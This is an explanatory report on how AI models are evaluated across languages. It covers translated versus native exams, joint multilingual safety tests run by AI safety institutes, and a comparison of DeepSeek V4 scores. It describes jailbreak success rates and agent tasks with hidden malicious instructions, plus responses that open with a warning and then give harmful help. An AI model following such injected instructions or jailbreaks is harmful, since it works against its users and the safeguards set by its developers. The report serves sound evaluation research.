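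*Apples to Apples?* tested this with 50 small models, five for each of ten languages, trained on translations of the same texts. The more tokens a language version used, the better its perplexity looked, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The same thing happened with BLOOM, a large multilingual model, where Russian had the best perplexity of four languages although the training data contained very little Russian. Dividing total surprise by characters or bytes instead of tokens put Chinese last, although Chinese was the second-largest part of the training data. Only comparing the total surprise over a whole sentence with the total for its translation ranked the languages in the order that the training data would suggest.

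### Questions about one country

Even a perfect translation of MMLU would contain many questions about the United States. To measure this, Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people read each one. They classed 792 questions (28%) as culturally sensitive, meaning that at least half the readers said the question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among those tied to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Among those tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and roughly three quarters of these required knowledge of the United States.

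The real share may be higher than 28%, because the sample gave every subject equal weight, while the complete test has far more law questions than chemistry questions. Readers marked 68% of the humanities questions as sensitive and only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. Every sampled question in the subject with the faulty Slovenian item was sensitive, because that subject's instructions refer to moral standards in the US. Some questions can't be translated at all. One asks what "American multiplication table" meant, and the answer is the growth of the US population. Plaza and colleagues found no Spanish equivalent for the phrase, and GPT-4 got the literal translation wrong.

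Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models from 2024 on the sensitive and neutral questions separately, and compared each ranking with the one for the whole sample. On average across the languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones, most by a single place. Chinese and Hindi were among the languages where the order changed most. The multilingual models from Cohere, the Canadian company that led the study, tended to rise on the sensitive questions.

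These figures overstate the effect of culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking, while a ranking based on the 792 sensitive questions is more affected by chance. The subjects also differ. Humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the neutral ones, so a model that is good at history may rise on the sensitive questions in any language. In a smaller version of the test with 200 questions of each kind, rankings still moved more on the sensitive half. Using equal numbers removes the difference in size, but doesn't by itself show how much of the movement is due to culture rather than subject.

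### What a translated score can support

A translated test is most useful for comparing models within one language. If two models answer the same Hindi questions with the same settings and scorer, most translation errors will affect both, and the higher-scoring model is probably better on this material in Hindi. The scorer still needs checking, because the two models may write numbers differently.

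Comparing one model's scores in two languages takes more care. *Apples to Apples?* accepts that a well-translated test can show how a model's performance on maths tasks differs between languages. It describes maths and reasoning tests as less sensitive to translation quality than other tests, and lists MMMLU among the high-quality human translations. The faults in MGSM and the vote on Hindi MMMLU are reasons to check both assumptions each time. The comparison seems sound for maths if the questions have been checked and the scorer handles local number formats.

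Knowledge tests support a narrower inference. A high score on American law questions in Hindi shows that a model can recall American law when asked in Hindi, but it is little evidence that the model could help a lawyer in Delhi. *Apples to Apples?* argues more generally that a faithful translation may still be unsuitable for comparison if its content is specific to one culture.

A good score on a translated MMLU also doesn't show that a model has mastered the language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) asked 53 models to judge whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences to test points of grammar absent from English. Most models did little better than chance, including some that translated competently, and the best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linguists kept the sentences that current models found hardest,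 so the results exaggerate how often models miss ordinary errors. But they do show that a model can understand a question well enough to answer it without a reliable sense of the language's grammar.

Governments are most likely to be offered the weakest comparison, which is between different models in different languages. Suppose an American developer reports 90% on MMLU in English and a Chinese developer reports 86% on a Chinese translation. The 4.3-point loss that Thellmann and colleagues estimated could explain the whole difference, although their estimate was for machine translation into European languages. Testing both models on both versions would show which scores higher in each language, but the questions would still favour knowledge of the United States. Exams written in each country would remove that bias, but *Apples to Apples?* warns that equal scores on two such exams don't show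 equal ability, because nobody has matched the difficulty of their questions.

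## National exams written in Chinese and in Nordic and Baltic languages

Questions in native benchmarks mostly come from existing school exams, university courses, professional licensing tests and quizzes, so they follow a national curriculum or national law and contain no translation errors.

### Chinese exams in 2023

C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle school to professional level. Huang, Bai and colleagues argued in *C-EVAL* (2023) that even a flawless translation of an English test would not be enough, because a model for Chinese users should know Chinese culture, history and law. The test's subjects include Mao Zedong Thought, the civil service exam, and the qualifying exams for lawyers, tax accountants and tour guides. CMMLU, another Chinese test from 2023, has questions on Chinese driving rules and food culture. MMLU has no counterpart to most of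 these topics.

Much of C-Eval would make sense in any country. About a third of the questions (4,495) are in science, mathematics and engineering. In one, a strong acid of pH 2 and a strong alkali of pH 13 make a mixture of pH 11, and the model has to find the ratio of their volumes. The answer, 9 parts acid to 1 part alkali, is the same in any curriculum.

Questions from China's national exams are easy to find online, so many models have probably been trained on them. Huang and colleagues therefore relied mainly on mock exams and small local exams, mostly taken from PDF and Word files. They also kept the answers to the 12,342 test questions private, and developers had to submit their models' answers to a website for marking.

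*Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (Zeng, 2023) used questions from past national exams. The best model scored 69.3% in clinical medicine, while no model scored above 23.9% in law. Chinese law is local knowledge, which may explain much of the difference. But guessing on questions with four options and one right answer would give an average score of 25%, so the question format or the scoring may also have lowered the law results.

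Huang and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that models do better on knowledge about their home country. Without worked examples in the prompt, the Chinese model GLM-130B scored 12.3 points below ChatGPT in science and mathematics, but only 2.2 below in social science and 1.1 below in the humanities. With five worked examples, GLM-130B's scores fell and ChatGPT's rose. The humanities gap grew to 7.6 points, though the gap in science and mathematics was still the largest, at 18.1. Chinese training data probably helped GLM-130B in the humanities, but the size of the benefit depends on the prompt. GPT-4, an American model, scored far above both in every category.

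C-Eval is now close to saturated. GPT-4's best average in 2023 was 68.7%. A DeepSeek model has the highest score, 92.8%, on LLM Reference's *C-Eval* page, which collects published results.

### What Chinese evaluators use now

Several of the current Chinese suites are platforms that run many tests. *OpenCompass* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents the platform of the same name as a remedy for inconsistent scoring criteria and scattered data. The platform can run both MMLU and C-Eval, so its overlap with American suites depends on which datasets the tester selects. FlagEval, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also combines Chinese and English tests. SuperCLUE concentrates on tasks in Chinese, including mathematics and coding tasks that test some of the same skills as American tests with different questions.

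The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tests American and Chinese models on its own benchmark, Fangsheng. According to CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report on the AI industry, the overall ability of leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, rose by 30% between the end of 2024 and December 2025. Percentage gains like this are hard to compare across benchmarks because they depend on where each scale starts. For example, a rise from 50 to 65 points is a 30% gain, but if blind guessing scores 25 points, the score above guessing rises from 25 to 40, a 60% gain.

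LLMEval is closer to a university exam, with open questions in the 13 disciplines that China's education ministry recognises, including agriculture and military science, which MMLU doesn't cover. LLMEval gives each model 1,000 questions drawn at random from a pool of 220,000, and uses an American model, GPT-4 Turbo, to mark the answers from 0 to 3. Drawing fresh questions for each model makes it harder to train on the test, but it also means that two models scoring around 80 out of 100 could differ by up to about 3.5 points just because they got different questions. LLMEval also publishes relative scores, which set the Chinese model Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro at 100%. Choosing another reference model would change all of these scores, even if no model's answers changed.

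Two rankings from a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong show how much the choice of tasks matters even within one language. *大语言模型推理能力榜* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning in Chinese and ranked Doubao 1.5 Pro first overall and GPT-5 second. For *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, the laboratory gave 37 Chinese and American models Olympiad-level problems and tasks that combine text with images, and the American models led. Harder tasks may have favoured the American models, but the settings also differed, because GPT-5 ran in automatic mode in the first ranking and its thinking mode was among the leaders on the Olympiad problems in the second.

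The same laboratory tests general language ability in Chinese and English, as Jiang, Li and Miao describe in *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*. According to HKU Business School's *General Language Capability Evaluation Datasets*, the questions draw on Chinese and English news, established benchmarks and suggestions from users. This gives each language natural material. But a model may score lower in Chinese only because the Chinese questions are harder.

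### Predicting a native score from a translated one

If a translated exam led to the same conclusions about models as a native one, testers could often use the translation instead of building a new exam. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) call this agreement proxy validity in *Gold vs. Translation*. They tested for it by comparing translated MMLU with six native benchmarks, using 29 open models in five languages. One benchmark, INCLUDE, has separate Estonian and Lithuanian sets, which makes seven pairings.

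In each language, the models answered about 2,800 MMLU questions that DeepL had translated. The native tests were:

- Skolprov, 545 questions from the Swedish university entrance exam and from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists
- SwedishFacts, 1,292 open questions about Swedish people and events
- Exam-ET, 1,614 questions from official Estonian school exams
- DanishCitizenTest, 668 questions from the Danish citizenship and residence exams
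- NRK-Quiz, 3,600 quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster
- INCLUDE, 224 Estonian and 534 Lithuanian exam questions

Thellmann and colleagues first compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two tests order every pair of models the same way and −1 when they order every pair in opposite ways. Between translated MMLU and Skolprov it was 0.89, and between translated MMLU and SwedishFacts it was 0.51. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so, ignoring ties, translated MMLU ordered about 22 pairs differently from Skolprov and about 100 differently from SwedishFacts. Agreement with Skolprov was weaker among the leading models, which are the ones governments mostly want to compare. The top five models were the same on both tests, but only one model was in the top three on both.

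High agreement is also easy to get when the models range from 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters, since large models tend to beat tiny ones on any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped to predict the native score after they had allowed for model size and proficiency in the language. They measured proficiency with Belebele, a reading comprehension test that has the same questions in many languages. For each pairing, they fitted two equations:

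Baseline: native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score

Extended: native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated MMLU score

R² is the share of the variation in the models' native scores that an equation accounts for. Incremental R² is how much R² rises when the translated score is added to the equation. For Skolprov, R² rose from 0.856 to 0.984, an increment of 0.128. To see how much this increment depended on the choice of models, Thellmann and colleagues redrew the 29 models at random 5,000 times, allowing repeats, and refitted the equations each time. The 95% interval for the increment ran from 0.038 to 0.253.

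| Native test | Culturally sensitive questions | Kendall's tau | R²: baseline → extended | Share of the remaining variation that the translated score explains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 14% | 0.89 | 0.856 → 0.984 | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 69% | 0.87 | 0.890 → 0.965 | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 86% | 0.85 | 0.934 → 0.975 | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 45% | 0.88 | 0.954 → 0.979 | 53% | Robust |
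| INCLUDE, Estonian | 17% | 0.72 | 0.818 → 0.877 | 32% | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95% | 0.82 | 0.951 → 0.960 | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 0.353 → 0.388 | 5% | Null |

The fifth column shows the squares of the partial correlations that Thellmann and colleagues published. They called an effect robust if it was statistically significant, its interval for d excluded zero, and it remained significant when they left out each of 17 model families in turn. The two marginal effects were significant with all 29 models but failed at least one of the other checks. The Danish effect, for example, lost significance when they left out either the Llama or the Qwen models.

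For SwedishFacts, the increment was 0.035 (p = 0.242), so an increase at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the translated score added nothing. The increment for Exam-ET was smaller, at 0.024, but robust. Size and reading ability already explained over 95% of the variation on Exam-ET, and the translated score explained about half of the rest. On SwedishFacts, size and reading ability left 65% unexplained, and the translated score explained only a twentieth of that. Comparing increments across tests without considering the baseline would therefore be misleading.

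The coefficient d differs greatly between the two Swedish tests. If two models have the same size and reading score but one scores 10 points higher on translated MMLU, the extended equation predicts that it will score 10.6 points higher on Skolprov and only 1.4 points higher on SwedishFacts.

SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven tests with open answers, so its results may reflect that format rather than local knowledge that a translated exam misses. MMLU and the other native tests are multiple choice, so a model can guess, or recognise an answer it couldn't have recalled. Thellmann and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. They suggest comparing open-ended tests that have little local content with multiple-choice tests about Sweden.

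DanishCitizenTest offers some indirect evidence, since it is multiple choice and almost entirely local, and the translated score added little there too. But model size and Danish reading ability already predicted 95% of the variation, so the translated score could add little even if the two tests agreed. Their rankings matched fairly well.

According to Thellmann and colleagues, a translated exam works best when its subjects overlap with those of the native exam, and becomes less reliable as the native content gets more local. The two Swedish tests fit this pattern well, but the other evidence is less consistent with it. NRK-Quiz gave a robust result although 86% of its questions are culturally sensitive, while the Estonian part of INCLUDE gave a marginal one with only 17%, perhaps because it has just 224 questions. The trend was not statistically significant among the six multiple-choice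 pairings. GPT-5.2 assigned the sensitivity labels. It agreed with the majority of three human readers on 90.6% of a sample of 500 questions, but it labelled too many as sensitive.

Thellmann and colleagues' results are a good reason to translate exams instead of testing only in English. When they added each model's English MMLU score to the baseline for Skolprov, R² rose only from 0.856 to 0.882. Adding the score on the Swedish translation as well raised it to 0.987, so the translation provided a lot of information about performance on Swedish exams that the English original didn't.

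These results may not carry over to Chinese, to better translations, or to the much larger models that governments care about most. Being able to predict a score also doesn't make the prediction a substitute for it. Thellmann and colleagues cite MultiLoKo, a test in 31 languages with both locally sourced and translated questions, where scores on the two kinds differ by more than 20 points for some models and languages.

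### Shared questions or local content

A translated exam keeps the same questions, so two governments can look for those that have changed in difficulty and repair or drop them. Translation is therefore the better starting point for science and mathematics, and the Skolprov result suggests that it also works for professional exams whose content is largely international. But the choice of questions still favours the country that wrote them.

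Native exams are better for finding out whether a model will be useful in a particular country. Thellmann and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks in which localised tests agreed more closely with human preferences than translated ones did, though the review didn't allow for strong models doing well on everything. But there is no known relation between a score of 80% on C-Eval and one of 80% on MMLU. If the Chinese exam is easier, the model that took it may be less able. Comparing students' results on the two exams wouldn't show which is harder for a model, because the students differ too, and a question that is hard for students may be easy for a model.

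Some designs combine the two approaches. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs English tests that experts have adapted into 19 languages with a separate set of questions about 34 cultures. Testers can report the score on the common questions for comparison between countries and the score on the cultural questions for local use. Averaging the two scores would bring back the problem, because the result would depend on how much weight the cultural questions got.

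Two governments could also each contribute an exam and test both countries' models on both. Suppose an American model scores 90% on the American exam and 80% on the Chinese one, while a Chinese model scores 86% and 88%. The American model leads by 4 points on the American exam and trails by 8 on the Chinese one. If g is the American model's general lead and h is the advantage a model gets on its own country's exam, then g + h = 4 and g − h = −8, so g is −2 and h is 6. The Chinese model is 2 points better overall, and the choice of exam moves the gap by 6 points in either direction. This assumes that a point means the same on both exams and that neither loses anything in translation, which the governments would have to check. Even without those assumptions, they could see a home advantage in the four scores that they would miss with only two.

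### Where local knowledge belongs

Whether local knowledge should count depends on what the test is meant to measure. If two states want to compare how well their models do mathematics, write software or reason about biology, questions on Mao Zedong Thought or American court cases only give the home country's model an advantage. Local knowledge is also irrelevant to most tests of weapons and cyberattack skills, since the underlying chemistry and computer code are the same in every country.

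Knowing local law is a large part of legal ability, so a single "law" score would be of little use to the Chinese and American governments. They would learn more by giving every model both countries' exams and reporting the two scores separately. To compare legal reasoning as well, they could supply the relevant statutes with each question, so that models wouldn't need to have memorised them.

Medicine is more international. Of Skolprov's 545 questions, 340 come from Swedish licensing exams for health professions, and scores on translated MMLU predicted scores on Skolprov better than those on any other native test. Anatomy and the signs of a heart attack are the same everywhere, but approved drugs, treatment guidelines and the way doctors write records vary. A common exam could cover the shared knowledge, with a national section for the rest. Exam scores are still limited evidence about clinical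 work. Thellmann and colleagues cite research in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks didn't predict performance on real clinical records. LLMEval's medical test is meant to be closer to practice, with 2,996 questions drawn from health records and expert-written clinical scenarios.

Even a test of dangerous capabilities should count local knowledge when it measures persuasion. A model that tries to influence Swedish voters will do better if it knows the parties, the recent scandals and how Swedes talk about them. A translated test about American gun control would miss most of that. The audience's country matters more here than the developer's, so a government worried about foreign influence would want to test every model, domestic or foreign, on its own citizens, in their language and on their disputes. If one model were tested on Swedes and another on Chinese citizens, the results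 still wouldn't show which was more persuasive, because one public may be harder to sway. Comparing the models would require testing both on the same audience.

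## Joint safety tests in ten languages

Local knowledge matters in safety tests too, because whether a model should help with a request can depend on the law and customs of the user's country. A safety test can therefore change its meaning in translation even if every word is translated correctly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise from early 2025 in which the Network tried out safety tests in ten languages. Singapore led the exercise, and participants came from nine of the Network's ten members, all except the United States.

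The institutes tested two downloadable models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They produced more than 6,000 translations of prompts from existing English and Japanese tests, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards). A response was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable or encourage harm. A third AI model, the judge, marked every response first. People at the institutes then marked the responses again, and their verdicts determined the published scores.

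### Scores by language

Averaged across the languages, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In the Japanese institute's own run, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for one model and about 14% for the other.

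Differences like these can cancel out in an average. The French scores were within about a point of the English ones overall, but 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which varied by language. Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 were jailbreaks, while the Cantonese set had 148 prompts and no jailbreaks. A model that responded acceptably to 60% of jailbreak prompts and 95% of all others, whatever the language, would score 82.4% on the full set and 95% on a set without jailbreaks. The headline averages may leave out the languages with partial translations, which would avoid this problem.

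Different people marked each language, so a strict annotator could make a language look less safe. In one case, the French and English versions of a response had similar content, but only the French annotator thought it gave enough detail to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote, so annotators were probably not the main cause. But most languages had few annotators, and Telugu had only one. South Korea used four, who often disagreed and sometimes changed their verdicts on a second reading. The scores also come from a single run in each language, although trial runs in a few languages had given consistent results.

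Two models from 2024 are weak evidence about current ones, and some newer models are less safe in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages to models from five developers. They counted each model separately at each randomness setting, for a total of 61 configurations. Of these, 22 had their highest share of unsafe responses in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek. The researchers found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of Grok's responses, so a failure to understand the requests probably doesn't explain why it seems safer in languages such as Bengali.

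They also used item response theory to separate a model's general safety from each prompt's difficulty, allowing for an overall shift in each language and a further shift for individual prompts. Their anchors were the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific shifts, though severe mistranslations caused some of the largest.

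### How the judge's errors change a comparison

The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rates for Farsi, French and Korean were between 6.7% and 8.9%, and those for the other four languages were 5% or less. If a tester relied on the judge alone, its score would be:

judge's score = annotators' score + share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected

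The disagreement rate is the sum of the two shares, so it limits the size of the score's error but doesn't show its direction. Suppose annotators would accept 800 of 1,000 responses in both English and Japanese, and the judge agrees with them on every English response but disagrees on 189 Japanese ones. If all 189 are harmful responses that the judge accepted, the Japanese score rises to 98.9% and the model looks 18.9 points safer in Japanese than in English. If all are harmless responses that it rejected, the score falls to 61.1% and the model looks 18.9 points less safe. Such errors can also hide a real gap. If annotators would accept 90% in English and 71.1% in Japanese, a judge that wrongly accepted another 18.9% in Japanese would give both languages 90%.

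The judge's actual errors in Japanese were mostly lenient. The Japanese institute published a full comparison for 400 responses from each model to the privacy, intellectual property and crime prompts.

| Japanese responses | Annotators | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, acceptable | 79.75% | 89.75% |
| Model 2, acceptable | 92.5% | 97.25% |
| Model 1, refusals | 38% | 16.75% |
| Model 2, refusals | 56% | 37.5% |

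The judge accepted every response that the annotators accepted, but it also accepted 40 of the 81 Model 1 responses and 19 of the 30 Model 2 responses that they rejected. This reduced the gap between the models from 12.75 points to 7.5. The judge also missed many refusals. The headline disagreement rates seem to include these misses, since the French institute found 3% disagreement about acceptability and 8% about refusals, and the headline rate for French is 8.3%. The 18.9% rate for Japanese may therefore overstate the possible error in the acceptability score.

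A tester can correct a judge's score by having people mark a sample of the responses. If the judge accepts a share m of unacceptable responses and never rejects an acceptable one, the corrected score is (judge's score − m) / (1 − m). For Model 1, m is 40/81, or 49.4%. Correcting Model 2's score with that figure gives (97.25 − 49.4) / (100 − 49.4), or 94.6%. That is closer to the annotators' 92.5% but still two points too high, because m was 63% for Model 2. With so few unacceptable responses, the difference between 49% and 63% could be due to chance, but it's safer to have people mark a sample for each model as well as for each language.

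The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the annotators was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted. The true error rates may be higher than the published ones, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and may have gone along with some of them. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them and found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

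Research with other AI judges gives mixed results. Many studies report agreement as a kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Zhang, Patel and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83 between GPT-5.2 and human annotators on 300 responses in ten languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, the older GPT-4o averaged 0.63 across languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites research in which the consistency of AI judges across languages averaged only about 0.3. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another, so a panel's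 verdict may depend on which judges it includes.

### Local law and polite refusals

Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers from Hong Kong but judged the responses by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in the poem expired 50 years later, at the end of 2015, so supplying the whole poem is lawful in Canada. Doing so could infringe copyright in the United Kingdom, where protection lasts 70 years after the author's death and the poem stays in copyright until the end of 2035.

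The prompt no longer tested misuse under Canadian law, which lets anyone copy the poem. An annotator who kept to the prompt's original purpose would reward a model for withholding the poem anyway. An annotator who applied Canadian law could accept both a refusal and the full text, so the item would no longer separate a model with good safeguards from one with none. Testers could drop such items in every language, which would keep the comparison fair but limit the test to things illegal everywhere. They could instead score each response by local law, but the result would measure compliance with different laws.

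Politeness affects the count of refusals. The institutes found that responses in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi tended to avoid a blunt "no", which speakers of those languages may find rude. Refusals in Farsi often began with an explanation, and the judge missed any refusal that did not come at the start of the response. In Mandarin, some responses pointed out that an activity was illegal and suggested a lawful alternative without explicitly refusing, so they counted as acceptable but not as refusals. A lower refusal rate in one of these languages may therefore reflect only a difference in wording. Acceptability is a better basis for comparison because it does not require an explicit refusal.

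The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin, and one answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. A "Telugu" safety score for that model mostly measures the safety of what it writes in English after reading Telugu. Some of the Telugu responses were incoherent or unrelated to the prompt, and annotators marked many of these as harmless. If the model got better at Telugu, it might give fewer such responses, and its safety score could fall.

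### Agents in nine languages

The Network tested agents in its third exercise. It published the results in July 2025 for a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

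The first strand used English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each language with simulated tools, such as email and banking functions. Most tasks (93) were openly malicious, and an agent passed only by refusing. Another 38 were harmless tasks that led the agent to text containing a hidden malicious instruction, which it had to ignore or reject. The other 25 were harmless but vague or risky, and the agent had to complete them safely or ask for clarification.

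The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average across the languages. These rates are far below the acceptability scores in the earlier exercise, but the models, tasks and definition of success had all changed. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, with no consistent pattern across types of task. South Korea's institute compared the same tasks in English and Korean and found 50 cases that passed only in English and nine that passed only in Korean. That difference is too large to be chance, so at least in Korean, the agents did perform worse than in English.

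An overall pass rate that combines malicious tasks with other tasks is misleading. An agent that refused everything would pass all 93 malicious tasks and fail the other 63, scoring 60%. The better agent scored only about 57% in its best language, although it was far more useful than an agent that always refuses. Accounts of the same exercise also differ on the better agent's English score. Canada's institute gives 57% and France's gives 60%, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable responses differently.

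The judges were less reliable than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The table compares pass rates from the Japanese institute's annotators with those from the better judge.

| Type of task | Agent | Annotators: English / Japanese | Judge: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | First | 49% / 44% | 66% / 58% |
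| Hidden malicious instruction | First | 66% / 58% | 26% / 29% |
| Harmless but risky request | Second | 28% / 35% | 72% / 48% |

On the harmless tasks, the annotators scored Japanese 7 points above English, while the judge scored English 24 points above Japanese. The sample is small, with only about 25 harmless tasks per language. But the judge was too lenient on two types of task and far too strict on the third, so a single correction for each language wouldn't have worked.

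Translation can also break an agent's tools. If a tool looks up a customer by name, the name must be spelt the same way in the task and in the tool's data. Some agents converted Telugu names back into English letters, and the lookup failed. In Telugu, 14% and 18% of the two agents' privacy tasks failed for technical reasons, compared with 1.3% and 11.6% in English. Such failures can lower or raise a safety score. An agent passes the safety test if it is unable to follow a hidden malicious instruction, but still fails if it starts a malicious task and can't finish it. Canada's institute suspected that an inability to follow hidden instructions was why one agent seemed to resist them better in Farsi than in English. It expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

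The cybersecurity strand measured capability in English. The UK and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and Intercode, which contain 40 and 79 exercises respectively. In each exercise, the agent must find a hidden string of text by breaking codes or exploiting weaknesses in software. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Adding reasoning instructions to the prompt made no significant difference. Neither did removing one tool, as the agents usually found another way to run the same commands. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped, though Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may need the higher limit. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. Laboratories that use the same temperature for both models could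 therefore still put one at a disadvantage.

Faults in the test environment were common. Searches of the transcripts for error messages suggested that they affected 13% of one model's failed attempts at Intercode and 40% of the other's. One task misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The scoring rule also matters. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a tester who counted any success as a solution would give it full credit for all 45.

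### Tests for severe risks

Neither exercise covered biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, which gives guidance on testing in several languages for risks from these weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. The guidance cites the ten-language exercise but contains no test results of its own. It recommends validating an AI judge separately for each language and culture, and reporting results by language, type of harm and elicitation method, along with how often the markers disagreed. It also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, since either the model or the filters around it may fail in a particular language.

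For severe risks, the Forum wants tests to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a user could already do. This requires a separate baseline for each language, because the web offers different information in each. Suppose English speakers complete 55% of a task with a search engine and 60% with a model, while speakers of another language complete 30% and 45%. The score with the model is higher in English, but the uplift is 5 points in English and 15 in the other language. Risk also depends on local conditions, since information that adds little risk where suppliers of biological materials check their customers may be much more dangerous where they don't.

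The Forum prefers to have native speakers with expertise in weapons or cyberattacks write tests from scratch, since tests translated from English can miss local risks. Like native exams, these tests would leave fewer common items for comparing countries.

Secrecy makes joint testing harder. For the ten-language exercise, Canada's institute translated prompts with Microsoft's Bing Translator and had native speakers correct them. The Forum warns that translators, translation services and annotation platforms can leak dangerous details unless testers have vetted them. Export controls may also restrict who can see the questions or review them in another country, which could rule out joint debugging like the institutes did in 2024.

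## DeepSeek V4 Pro by its maker's tests and by the US government's

China took no part in the Network's exercises, so comparisons between Chinese and American models come from their makers, from private testers and from government bodies working separately. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But CAISI ran its own test suite and found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

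V4 is an open-weight model. Anyone can download the numbers (weights) that determine its behaviour, so CAISI could run it without DeepSeek's help. Both sets of results may be accurate, because the two suites mostly contain different tasks.

### Near-ties and wide gaps

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, was the strongest American model in the comparison.

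| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% | 3 points |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% | 3 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 6 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | 5 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 7 |
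| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | 34 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% | 33 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% | 39 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the last three benchmarks, none of which are in DeepSeek's report. PortBench, a private test built by CAISI, requires a model to rewrite a working program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a set that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has shown to few outsiders. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult cybersecurity exercises. CAISI ran V4 on only some of them and used a statistical model to estimate its score of 32% on the full set.

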